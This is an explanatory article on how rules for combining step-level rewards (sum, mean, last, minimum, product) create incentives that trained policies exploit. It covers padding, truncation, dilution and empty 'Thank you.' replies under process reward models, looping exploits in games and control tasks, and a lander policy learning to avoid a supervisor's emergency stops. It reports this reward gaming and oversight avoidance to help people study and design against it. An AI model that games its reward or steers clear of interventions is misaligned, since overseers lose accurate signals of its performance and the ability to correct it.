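# Aggregating dense rewards: what summed, averaged, final and minimum scores lead policies to exploit

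## From many small rewards to one training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives numerical rewards, and changes so as to receive more of them. Sometimes the only reward comes at the end, when a game finishes or an answer proves right. That can be too little to learn from, so designers often use a *dense reward*, which scores every move, word or line of reasoning along the way. Training needs a single number to increase, so an *aggregation rule* combines the scores. It may add them up, average them, keep only the last or keep only the lowest. The choice of rule affects which behaviour earns the most reward, and training tends to move the system towards that behaviour whether or not its designer wanted it.

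### Policy, trajectory and return

The system being trained is the *policy*. Formally, it is a function that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One complete run of the policy is a *trajectory*, made up of steps. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the policy turns the heater on or off and earns a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. If the room passes through 66, 68, 70 and 73 degrees, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

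The *return* at a step is the total reward from that step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every reward counts in full, and the thermostat's return from the first step is 2. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The first step earned no reward, but its return is positive because heating the cold room made the later rewards possible.

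### A written response as a trajectory

A language model writes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), applies the scheme above by treating the prompt plus everything written so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory. An *outcome reward* is zero at every token except the last, which receives one score for the whole response, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A dense reward also assigns scores at earlier tokens. Lambert notes that training on human preferences usually sets γ to 1, which removes discounting, because the completion as a whole is what matters.

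Single tokens in a mathematical argument are hard to judge, so many methods score larger *steps*. Where a step ends is largely a matter of convention. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to put each step on a new line. Other methods, described in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), split the text at tokens where the model was very uncertain what to write next. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats a thought, an action and the resulting observation as one step for an agent that analyses data by writing and running code. The same content can therefore count as five steps or ten. Sullivan and Koller define a step scorer broadly enough to cover all these cases, as something that takes a trajectory and returns a list of its pieces with a reward for each. Under this definition,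 scoring only the outcome returns a list with one entry.

### Where dense scores come from

The simplest source is a formula that a person writes, such as the thermostat's reward. Another example is the reward in CartPole, a standard control exercise in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. The policy earns 1 for every step on which the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track, and the run ends at the first failure. Hand-written rewards are common in games and control tasks, where a program can measure the relevant facts directly.

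Nobody can write such a formula for whether an answer is helpful. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people instead compare responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a numerical output, to score the preferred response higher. The standard training loss for a pair is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, and the scale has no natural zero.

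A reward model of this kind normally produces one score, at the end of the response, so dense rewards enter RLHF in other ways. Training usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and some algorithms subtract it token by token. Other methods recover scores for individual tokens or steps from a model trained only on labels for whole responses.

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores individual reasoning steps. To train one, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the steps of machine-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, collecting about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their PRM estimates, after each step, the probability that the step is correct.

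Human labels are expensive, so other PRMs learn from labels that a program generates. One such method, Math-Shepherd, has a language model finish a partial solution several times and checks how often the completions reach the right answer. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes an experiment with eight completions for each intermediate step. If six succeed, the estimated chance of success is 0.75.

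A PRM's score can mean that a step is correct, or that the solution so far (the prefix) will probably succeed. These two meanings can give different scores. A line that restates the question is correct but may not change the chance of success. A wrong line can still score well on the second meaning if the model usually notices the mistake and recovers.

How to aggregate the scores depends on what they measure. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is free of error. Lightman and colleagues defined a solution's score this way. Multiplying does not work when each score is the chance of eventual success. If ten prefixes in a row each have a 0.75 chance of ending well, the product is about 0.06, even though the solution is as promising as it was at the start. The latest score is the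 more natural summary in this case.

### How scores change the policy

Most of the training discussed here uses *policy-gradient* methods. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the training program computes a return for each. It then subtracts a *baseline*, such as the average return, to get the *advantage*. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely, by an amount that grows with the size of the advantage. The update for an action a in situation s is proportional to A · ∇log π(a | s), where π is the policy, A is the advantage, and the gradient term gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely.

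Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Subtracting their average, 0.7, gives advantages of +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. Training makes the response that scored 0.6 rarer because the policy's other attempts did better on average. This average is a baseline, used to reduce noise. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged, so such a baseline cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong thing.

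Two algorithms recur in the language-model experiments. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) takes its baseline from a second network, the value function, which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. Different tokens in one response can therefore have different advantages. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance in the favoured direction.

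*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, does not use a value function. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says this network is typically as large as the policy. GRPO instead takes the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline, subtracts it from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This turns the four advantages above into roughly +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. With an outcome reward, every token of a response has the same advantage, while with step scores, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that follow. The usual loss also divides by the response's length, which is a separate choice.

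### Four ways to combine the scores

Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the step scores of a response with n steps. The table lists the four main rules and the score each produces for a response whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | 2.9 |
| Mean | (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n | 0.725 |
| Last | rₙ | 0.9 |
| Minimum | min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) | 0.2 |

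The third step is probably a mistake. The minimum depends only on that step's score, while the last score reflects the mistake only if the PRM takes earlier errors into account when scoring the final step. In this example, the product is about 0.15 and behaves much like the minimum. Other rules reward the change from one score to the next instead of the scores themselves.

All of these are in use. Qiu and colleagues describe the sum and the mean as the typical ways to get a reward for a whole trajectory. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score. A rule can also give each step its own return, as in the thermostat example. Without discounting, each step's return is the sum of its own score and all later scores, so the four steps in the table have returns of 2.9, 2.0, 1.1 and 0.9.

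### Choosing an answer versus training a policy

An aggregation rule has two different uses, selection and training. In selection, most often best-of-N, a fixed policy writes N answers, the rule scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. In training, the same score becomes the reward.

When scores are used to select among solutions, the choice between sensible aggregation rules often makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues picked among 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems, and deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them. Choosing by the product of the step scores gave a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, and choosing by the minimum gave one for 77.6%. When they counted neutral steps as wrong instead of right, the minimum did slightly better, with 77.8% against 77.4%. The highest and lowest of these results differ by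 only four problems. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similarly small gap between the last score and the product when choosing among eight answers. The last score led by one percentage point for one small model (24.7% against 23.7%, averaged over three benchmarks) and tied for a larger one.

How the PRM got its labels can matter more. *SPARE* (2025) found that, with its own labelling method, selecting by the last score worked best, while selecting by the minimum or the product sometimes did worse than using a model trained only on outcomes. Earlier work with other labels favoured the minimum or the product. This is roughly what one would expect if different labelling methods produce scores that mean different things.

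Selection can also go wrong, because a larger pool contains more answers that the PRM overrates, and the rule will select them. In one setting in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), using the small model Rho-Math-1B, accuracy on one mathematics benchmark fell from 43.62% with 8 candidates to 29.54% with 128. Still, best-of-N can only pick from what the fixed policy writes. An answer that the policy produces once in a million tries will almost never be among 128 candidates, however highly the rule would score it.

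Training removes that limit. If a quirk of form raises the aggregated reward, responses with that quirk score above the baseline, and the updated policy produces more of them in the next round of sampling. Over many rounds, the policy can reshape its output around the aggregation rule. *Padding* means adding steps or tokens that raise the aggregated reward without helping the task. *Truncation* means stopping early, or leaving out needed steps, because continuing would lower the aggregated reward. *Dilution* means raising an average by surrounding a bad step with easy, high-scoring ones.

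These problems occur in practice. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps, or used extremely few, with no gain in accuracy. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) tested dilution directly by training models on medical exam questions with either the mean or the minimum of the PRM's step scores, keeping the other settings the same. With the minimum, accuracy rose and stayed above the starting model's, but with the mean it ended up 0.9 points below, even as the reward climbed towards its maximum of 1.0.

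The drop in accuracy is small, but the near-perfect reward beside it is hard to explain except as exploitation of the score. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* compared the product, minimum, maximum and mean for selecting among finished answers rather than for training, and the mean did slightly better than the others. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they are not a controlled test of selection against training, but they make it unsafe to choose a training reward from best-of-N results alone.

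## What each aggregation rule pays for one more step or one fewer

During training, a policy can change the number of steps it writes as well as their content, so every aggregation rule creates an incentive about length. To calculate that incentive, suppose a response has n steps, with mean score m, lowest score u and last score rₙ, and the policy adds a step at the end that scores r.

| Rule | Effect on the reward | The extra step pays if |
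|---|---|---|
| Sum | rises by r | r is above 0 |
| Mean | changes by (r − m) / (n + 1) | r is above the mean |
| Last | changes by r − rₙ | r is above the old last score |
| Minimum | changes by min(0, r − u) | never |
| Product | multiplied by r | never, if scores lie between 0 and 1 |

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) used the mean, product, minimum and maximum as rewards for PPO. It included the maximum on the idea that one decisively good step might be enough to reach the answer.

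### Reading the formulas

Under the sum, each new step adds its own score to the total, whatever came before it. If filler scores above zero, adding it raises the total, and the hundredth sentence of filler adds as much as the first. If each step has its own return, the new step also raises the return of every earlier step, so training reinforces the whole response for having led to the filler. Discounting limits this, because a filler step with score r that comes k places later adds only γᵏr, and an endless run of filler adds at most r / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.95, the limit is 95, still far more than the return of a short solution.

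The formula for the mean comes from dividing the new total, nm + r, by n + 1 and subtracting m. Filler pays here only if it scores better than the response's average so far, so a weak response gains more from it than a strong one. The gain also shrinks with each repetition. After k filler steps that each score f, the mean is

f − n(f − m) / (n + k),

which approaches f and never passes it. This is dilution in its exact form: a bad step keeps its low score, but its share of the average falls from 1/n to 1/(n + k).

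*SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for agents that operate a computer, averages step scores so that "a longer rollout earns no extra reward for taking more steps". Extra steps that score exactly the average add no reward, but a run of easy actions that score above it would still raise the reward.

An average can hide a failure even when the number of scored items is fixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes checklist rewards, where a judge marks each criterion and the reward is a weighted mean of the marks. A response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. One remedy keeps the weighted mean but groups some criteria, so that a response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it.

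When the reward is the final step's score, only that step counts directly. Adding a confident closing sentence raises the reward if it scores higher than the step before it, and cutting the final step raises the reward if the previous step scored higher.

Adding a step never raises the minimum. Filler that scores above the current lowest step leaves the minimum unchanged, so the policy can't use it to dilute a low score. Omitting the weakest step does raise the minimum, even when the solution needs that step. Longer responses also have more chances to contain a low score, especially when the scores are noisy.

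The product shrinks with every step that scores below 1. Ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36, although no single step looks doubtful. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the scores' logarithms, which are all zero or negative, so the product creates the same pressure to stop early as a sum of penalties.

### A worked example

Suppose a four-step solution scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, with a probable mistake in the third step. The policy could add six filler steps that score 0.95 each, stop after the second step, or replace the whole solution with a single empty sentence that the PRM scores at 0.99.

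| Response | Sum | Mean | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 2.9 | 0.725 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.194 |
| Padded with six filler steps | 8.6 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.143 |
| Stopped after step two | 1.7 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| One empty sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The padded response scores highest under the sum by a wide margin, and the empty sentence scores lowest. Under all the other rules, the empty sentence scores highest, so switching from the sum to the minimum removes the reward for padding but makes a response with no content the best option.

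The mean gives padding and stopping early almost the same reward, 0.86 and 0.85. Padding dilutes the bad step's low score, while stopping early avoids the step altogether. None of the five rules ranks the full solution first. It comes last under the mean and ties for last with its padded version under the minimum.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models trained on mathematics problems with a PRM and a rule close to the minimum eventually learned to give such empty replies: "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The PRM scores text from left to right, so its score for a polite sentence can't reflect the missing solution, and the sentence itself contains no error to penalize.

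Transforming the scores before averaging them can favor such a sentence even more. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) considered a rule for selecting answers that averages the odds, p / (1 − p), instead of the probabilities. A step at 0.9 then counts as 9 and a step at 0.99 as 99. The full solution averages 5.6, and the empty sentence gets 99.

### Adding a constant to every score

The sum is also weak because its ranking of responses can change with the scale's zero point. Subtracting 1 from every score in the example, so that a perfect step scores 0 and any other step is negative, lowers the sum by the number of steps, so longer responses lose more. The same change lowers the mean, the last score and the minimum by 1 for every response, which leaves their rankings unchanged.

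| Response | Steps | Original sum | Sum after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 4 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Padded with six filler steps | 10 | 8.6 | −1.4 |
| Stopped after step two | 2 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| One empty sentence | 1 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The order under the sum has reversed completely. Padding was the best choice and is now the worst, and the shortest response wins. (The product stops making sense, because its sign now depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.)

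No constant between 0 and 1 makes the full solution score highest. Padding beats it when the constant is below 0.95, the score of a filler step, and stopping after step two beats it when the constant is above 0.6, the average score of the two steps left out. Every constant falls in at least one of these ranges, and those between 0.6 and 0.95 fall in both.

This matters for reward models that learn from comparisons, since the standard loss doesn't fix their zero point. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if, from any given situation, all possible trajectories have the same length. If lengths can differ, the constant can change which policies are best. In a task where the policy should reach a goal, shifting the reward per step to any positive value makes every optimal policy avoid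 the goal, because reaching it would end the rewards. *DERAIL* (2020) isolates the problem in two test tasks with three states each. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the sign alone determines whether the policy should continue or stop.

*ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tests the argument directly in a recommender system. A small policy was trained to recommend a series of up to ten items that gradually leads a user towards a chosen target. Each item's reward was the resulting increase in the user's predicted interest in the target. These rewards were positive on average, and the series grew to the ten-item limit. The researchers then repeated the training, this time scaling the rewards by their standard deviation and subtracting a constant from each. They varied the constant from 0 to 1 across runs.

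With small constants, the paths still grew to about ten items. At 0.6, their length swung from one epoch to the next without settling. At 0.8 they shrank to about one item, and at 1.0 to almost none. The experiment used one dataset and one kind of reward, but the switch from padding to truncation matches the arithmetic.

Their own remedy subtracts the measured average reward per step from each step's reward. An average step then adds nothing to the total, while better steps raise it and worse steps lower it. With this change, path lengths settled at three or four items. They measured the average during the first epoch and then froze it, so in principle a policy whose steps improve a great deal after that could again raise its total by adding steps.

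### Why no linear weighting solves both problems

The sum accumulates a constant offset, and the mean weakens the effect of any single step. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* that no weights in between avoid both faults.

Their lemma concerns rules that multiply each score by a non-negative weight and add the results. The weights may depend on the length of the response, T, and on the position of the step. Suppose a designer wants two things at every length:

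- If every step has the same non-zero score μ, the total stays within some fixed bound M.
- If one step scores δ > 0 and all others score zero, the total is at least νδ, wherever that step falls. Here ν is a fixed positive number.

No choice of weights meets both requirements. The second forces every weight to be at least ν, so the T weights add up to at least νT. A constant score of μ then gives a total with absolute value at least |μ|νT, which exceeds any fixed bound once the response is long enough.

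Familiar rules fail in different ways:

| Rule | Size of the total when every step scores μ | Effect of one step scoring δ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | \|μ\|T | δ |
| Mean | \|μ\| | δ / T |
| Last | \|μ\| | δ at the final step, 0 elsewhere |
| Discounted sum | at most \|μ\| / (1 − γ) | shrinks towards 0 for later steps |
| Sum divided by √T | \|μ\|√T | δ / √T |

The last row is the obvious compromise, and it has both problems in a milder form.

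The problem is most serious for token scores, because a response can contain thousands of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues measured one such score, which compares the probability a model assigns to each token with and without a helpful hint. It averaged −0.033 per token in correct responses and −0.050 in incorrect ones. Correct responses score higher on average, as they should, but both averages are negative. If those averages held at every length, a correct response of 2,000 tokens would total about −66 and an incorrect one of 1,000 tokens about −50. The sum would favour the incorrect response because it is shorter. The mean would rank the two correctly, but a single decisive token would shift the mean by only 1/2,000 of that token's score in the longer response and 1/1,000 in the shorter one.

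The lemma depends on μ being nonzero. *ProRL* can avoid that condition by subtracting the average score, which removes the offset before it accumulates in the sum, at least while the estimate of the average remains accurate.

It also does not cover non-linear rules such as the minimum. At any length, the minimum is μ if every step scores μ, and −δ if one step scores −δ and the rest score zero. The minimum therefore stays bounded as steps are added and still responds fully to a single mistake, which no linear rule can do. However, it ignores a single success, since it is zero when one step scores +δ and the rest score zero. The maximum responds fully to a single success but ignores a single mistake.

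A non-linear rule can meet both requirements and still not be useful. For example, passing the sum through a function that flattens out at 1, such as the hyperbolic tangent, satisfies both. But on a long response with a positive offset, the sum would already lie on the flat part, so one good or bad step would barely change the reward. The lemma doesn't rule this out because it tests an important step only when every other step scores zero, which is rare with real scores.

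### From the incentive to what training finds

All of these calculations describe which responses earn the most. Whether a policy learns to produce them depends on the training process.

Length is easy to learn, because ordinary sampling already produces longer and shorter responses. Hou and colleagues analyse a policy that makes only one decision, stopping with probability p after each step. If step t brings an average reward of μₜ and the limit is L steps, the expected total is

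J(p) = μ₁ + μ₂(1 − p) + … + μ_L(1 − p)^(L−1).

When all the averages are positive, lowering p always raises J. The paper proves that gradient ascent then drives p towards zero at least as fast as a constant divided by training time. The full recommender behaved similarly, and within a few hundred updates it produced paths of nearly maximum length that were almost identical for every user.

They attribute the problem to "the optimization trajectory, not the optimum itself". The best possible policy might well produce long paths of good items, but early in training the sampled paths differed more often in length than in quality, so the policy learned to extend paths before it learned what to recommend.

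The choice of algorithm can even reverse the direction in which path length drifts. Another experiment kept the normalised rewards the same and changed only the method of estimating the policy gradient. By the tenth epoch, plain policy gradients without a baseline had reduced the average path to 1.5 items, while GRPO had held it at the maximum of ten since the first epoch. Methods that credited each step only with later rewards, including the paper's own, settled at about four. In theory, the choice of estimator mainly affects noise, but the noise was evidently enough to send training to opposite extremes, at least for this small model. A drift in length is therefore weak evidence about an aggregation rule unless the gradient estimator stays the same.

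A constant offset can also affect learning in tasks that never end, even though it does not change which policy is best. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that adding a constant to every reward made standard methods perform much worse, while methods that subtracted the average reward were unaffected.

When positive step rewards are summed, each extra sentence raises the total, so a policy can be rewarded for padding without first finding anything unusual. Other exploits require the policy to produce an unusual reply by chance. Cheng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems per training step, or 256,000 responses over a 500-step run. A reply that the policy initially produces once in a million attempts would have only about a 23% chance of appearing at least once in that run, unless training made it more common first.

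Two sets of experiments show how much discovery varies. Neither compares aggregation rules, but both follow policies that have a known exploit available.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on scores from an AI judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or praise for itself. They tried four features on two datasets. The model never learned to exploit the bonus in two of the eight settings, and in the other six it started doing so between step 68 and step 478. When the task was following instructions, it began exploiting the bonus for particular words at step 116, but the bonus for self-praise only at step 478. Ordinary learning may have made the words more common, because early responses containing them were slightly more likely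 to be good, while early responses that praised themselves were less likely to be good. This explanation is plausible but not established, since the model learned to exploit the bonus in only six cases.

Wang and colleagues distinguish how easily a policy discovers an exploit from how quickly its use of the exploit can then grow. When a rigid format earned a bonus, its use grew unusually slowly after discovery. The model could produce that format only 66% of the time even when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

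In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers used a loophole. The same starting model reached that point at very different times depending on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem. A model that used the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. By choosing a better order for the same problems, they could train for 96.6% longer before reaching that point.

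Developers can also change the objective itself. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model subtracts β times a measure of the difference between the two policies, called the *KL divergence*. With this penalty, the best policy gives a response y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β),

where π₀ is the original model and R is the aggregated reward. The size of an exploit's advantage now matters as well as its sign. In the worked example, padding gains 5.7 over the full solution under the sum and 0.135 under the mean. Suppose the original model is a million times less likely to write the padded version. At the optimum, padding still becomes the more common of the two under the sum if β is below about 0.41. Under the mean, β has to be below about 0.01.

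Cheng and colleagues used a penalty coefficient β of 0.001. Under the minimum, the empty sentence in the example scores 0.69 higher than the full solution, and the penalty would have to be about fifty times stronger to keep the empty sentence rare from the same starting odds. A penalty this weak may delay an exploit, but it does little to offset the reward gained from it.

An outcome reward can deter truncation, but it does not deter padding. Suppose the full solution recovers from its third step and reaches the right answer, which earns an extra reward of 1. The empty sentence and the response that stops early do not earn this reward, so the full solution now scores higher than both under every rule in the table. The padded response contains the same right answer and earns the same extra reward, so its advantage over the full solution is unchanged.

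Cheng and colleagues' experiments fit the first half of this. With process rewards alone, the meaningless replies took over around step 270. When they added a reward of 1 for correct answers on a tenth of the problems, about 800 of 8,000, training remained stable. Averaged over all problems, that reward adds at most 0.1 per response, less than the 0.69 that the empty sentence gains in the example. Either the gap between the real scores in their experiments was much smaller than in the example, or the added reward kept the policy away from an exploit that would still have increased its reward.

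## Summed rewards in games and control tasks

Padding and truncation predate language models. In a game or a control task, the policy's own actions usually determine when a run ends, such as when a robot falls over, a boat crosses the finish line or a car hits a wall. If the summed reward favours longer or shorter runs, the policy can therefore learn to delay or hasten the end, and the quickest way to end a run may be a bad one, such as a crash.

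### Staying alive and giving up

Suppose a policy earns +1 for every step it survives, with γ = 0.99, and a goal pays 10 and ends the run. Surviving for ever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A policy that stands beside the goal and never touches it therefore earns ten times as much as one that takes it at once. The distance to the goal makes no difference. If the policy survives for k steps and then collects a goal worth V, its return is

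(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ) + γᵏV,

which is more than 1 / (1 − γ) only if V is. The goal would have to pay over 100.

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting. A pit three steps away gives −10 and ends the run, and a goal twenty steps away gives +5. Walking into the pit totals −3 − 10 = −13, and walking to the goal totals −20 + 5 = −15, so the best policy walks into the pit. The 17 steps it saves outweigh the 15-point difference between the two endings. A pit penalty above 12 would make reaching the goal score higher, but if the goal were forty steps away, the penalty would have to exceed 32.

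Designers often try to solve this problem with very large rewards or penalties for how an episode ends. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of robot cars, gives a reward of 500 for reaching the exit and penalties of 100 for a collision and 500 for a crash. It also rewards speed and turning at each step, to discourage the car from freezing. By the formula above, with γ = 0.99, reaching the exit yields a higher return than driving around forever only if these per-step rewards average less than 5.

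### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a policy to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they rewarded progress towards the goal, but they did not penalize riding away from it, so the policy learned to ride in a loop.

Suppose each metre of progress toward the goal adds 1 to the total reward, moving away subtracts nothing, and the goal is 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there gives a total of 1,000. A lap of a circle 40 metres across brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back, so each lap adds about 40. Without discounting, 25 laps match the whole journey, and further laps exceed it. If each metre of retreat subtracted 1, a lap would add nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*,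 traced well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that don't cancel in this way.

Rewarding progress without penalising retreat does not always produce loops, because other terms in the sum can outweigh the progress reward. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm with such a reward, set at 1 per metre of progress. Every step also subtracted 0.05 plus the remaining distance to the goal in metres, and the arm could move at most about 0.05 metres per step. Moving back and then forward again would therefore add about 0.05 for progress and subtract at least 0.10. Removing the progress reward made little difference to the results.

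OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loop, found by a policy trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The policy found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the policy still scored on average 20% more than human players.

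The reward was the game's own score, which the researchers had assumed would reflect success in the race. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to circling. If each target had given points only once, circling the lagoon would eventually have stopped adding to the score.

Rewards learned from people can create the same opportunity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the game Montezuma's Revenge. The player in this game climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward already gave credit for reaching the top rung, because good outcomes usually followed. Completing the level ended the game and all further reward, so the policy stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

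Unlike the cases above, *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) compares the sum with another rule, in a task where the policy searches for situations in which a mobile robot might cause a collision. With summed risk scores, the policy kept repeating situations of medium risk. Ending runs that stayed in the robot's sensor zone too long reduced this problem but didn't remove it. When the researchers rewarded only the highest risk in a run, they found no further cases of this repetition, and the policy caused more collisions, of more kinds. The maximum suits this task because one dangerous moment is enough to expose a fault.

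Published results probably understate how often such loops occur. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found no blatant examples in research on self-driving cars, but suggests that designers caught them through trial and error and adjusted the rewards before publication.

### Living bonuses and step costs

A constant reward for each step survived is often called a living bonus, and many designers add one. *SafeExplorer* (2026) notes that the bonus is 1.0 per step in Ant, a standard simulation of a four-legged robot. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to move, includes a constant survival reward to discourage behavior that ends a run early and to keep the total reward positive. An untrained robot moves badly and collects penalties, so without a bonus it may lose less by falling immediately.

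*Robot Crash Course* (2025), which trains robots to fall softly, adds a constant to the reward for another reason. The policy then gets positive rewards from the start, which makes learning easier.

A living bonus does little harm when staying upright is most of the task, but it is riskier when the policy ought to finish. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) considers giving a reward for ventilator-free days at every step instead of once at the end, and warns that doing so normally favours longer episodes. This reward avoids the problem because it shrinks to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. The reward for the patient's survival does not shrink, so the researchers judged it unsuitable to give at every step.

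Step penalties can have the opposite effect. In Hao's preliminary runs, hitting an obstacle ended the run, and policies trained without the extra penalties for approaching obstacles collapsed to a 100% collision rate. Hao calls this a failure to learn and let later runs continue after a collision. With the final coefficients, the penalty for a collision was 0.2, the same as for a single step taken 15 centimetres from the goal (0.05 + 0.15). A policy that could not yet reach the goal could therefore lose less reward by crashing than by continuing. The bonus of 5 for reaching the goal would make crashing much less advantageous for a policy that could get there. Ending runs early to avoid further step penalties is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but the experiment did not test it.

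Even a reward of zero per step can leave a policy with no reason to finish its task. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies policies that receive −1 when a supervisor presses an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. In one task, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander if it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained with an existing method learned to avoid the ground altogether. Landing safely and never landing both earn a total of zero, so the reward did not favor either. When the researchers kept the policy close to an earlier one that had already learned something about landing, the lander completed the task.

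### When a learned reward has only one sign

A designer can add a living bonus or a step penalty without noticing. This happened in *adversarial imitation learning*, where a policy learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. A second model, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the policy. The policy gets more reward for steps that look like the expert's, and the sign of that reward depends on the exact formula.

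| Reward per step | Sign | What the sum favours |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | staying in the run |
| log D | never positive | ending the run |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | depends on D |

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows the first bias with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal.

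The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both records, so D is 1/2 and the reward is −log(1/2) ≈ 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the other policy's, so D is 2/3 and the reward is about 1.10. The expert never moves back from 2 to 1, so that step earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

- Expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78
- Loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

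The loop has a higher return than the expert's path even though the discriminator correctly assigns zero reward to the backward step. The expert's path would have the higher return only if the first move earned less than about 2% of the reward for the move to the goal, but it earns 63%.

With log D, the reward at every step is negative, so a policy can raise its total by ending the run in tasks where it should survive. The third formula can give rewards of either sign, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes the clumsy policy from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that policies then commonly learn to end runs early instead of imitating the expert.

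The underlying fault is that all three methods implicitly assign zero to everything after the run. Zero is the worst possible score under the first formula and the best possible score under the second. The repair adds an explicit *absorbing state*, which a run enters when it ends and never leaves, and has the discriminator learn a reward for it. If rₐ is that reward, the last real step has the return

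r_T + γrₐ / (1 − γ).

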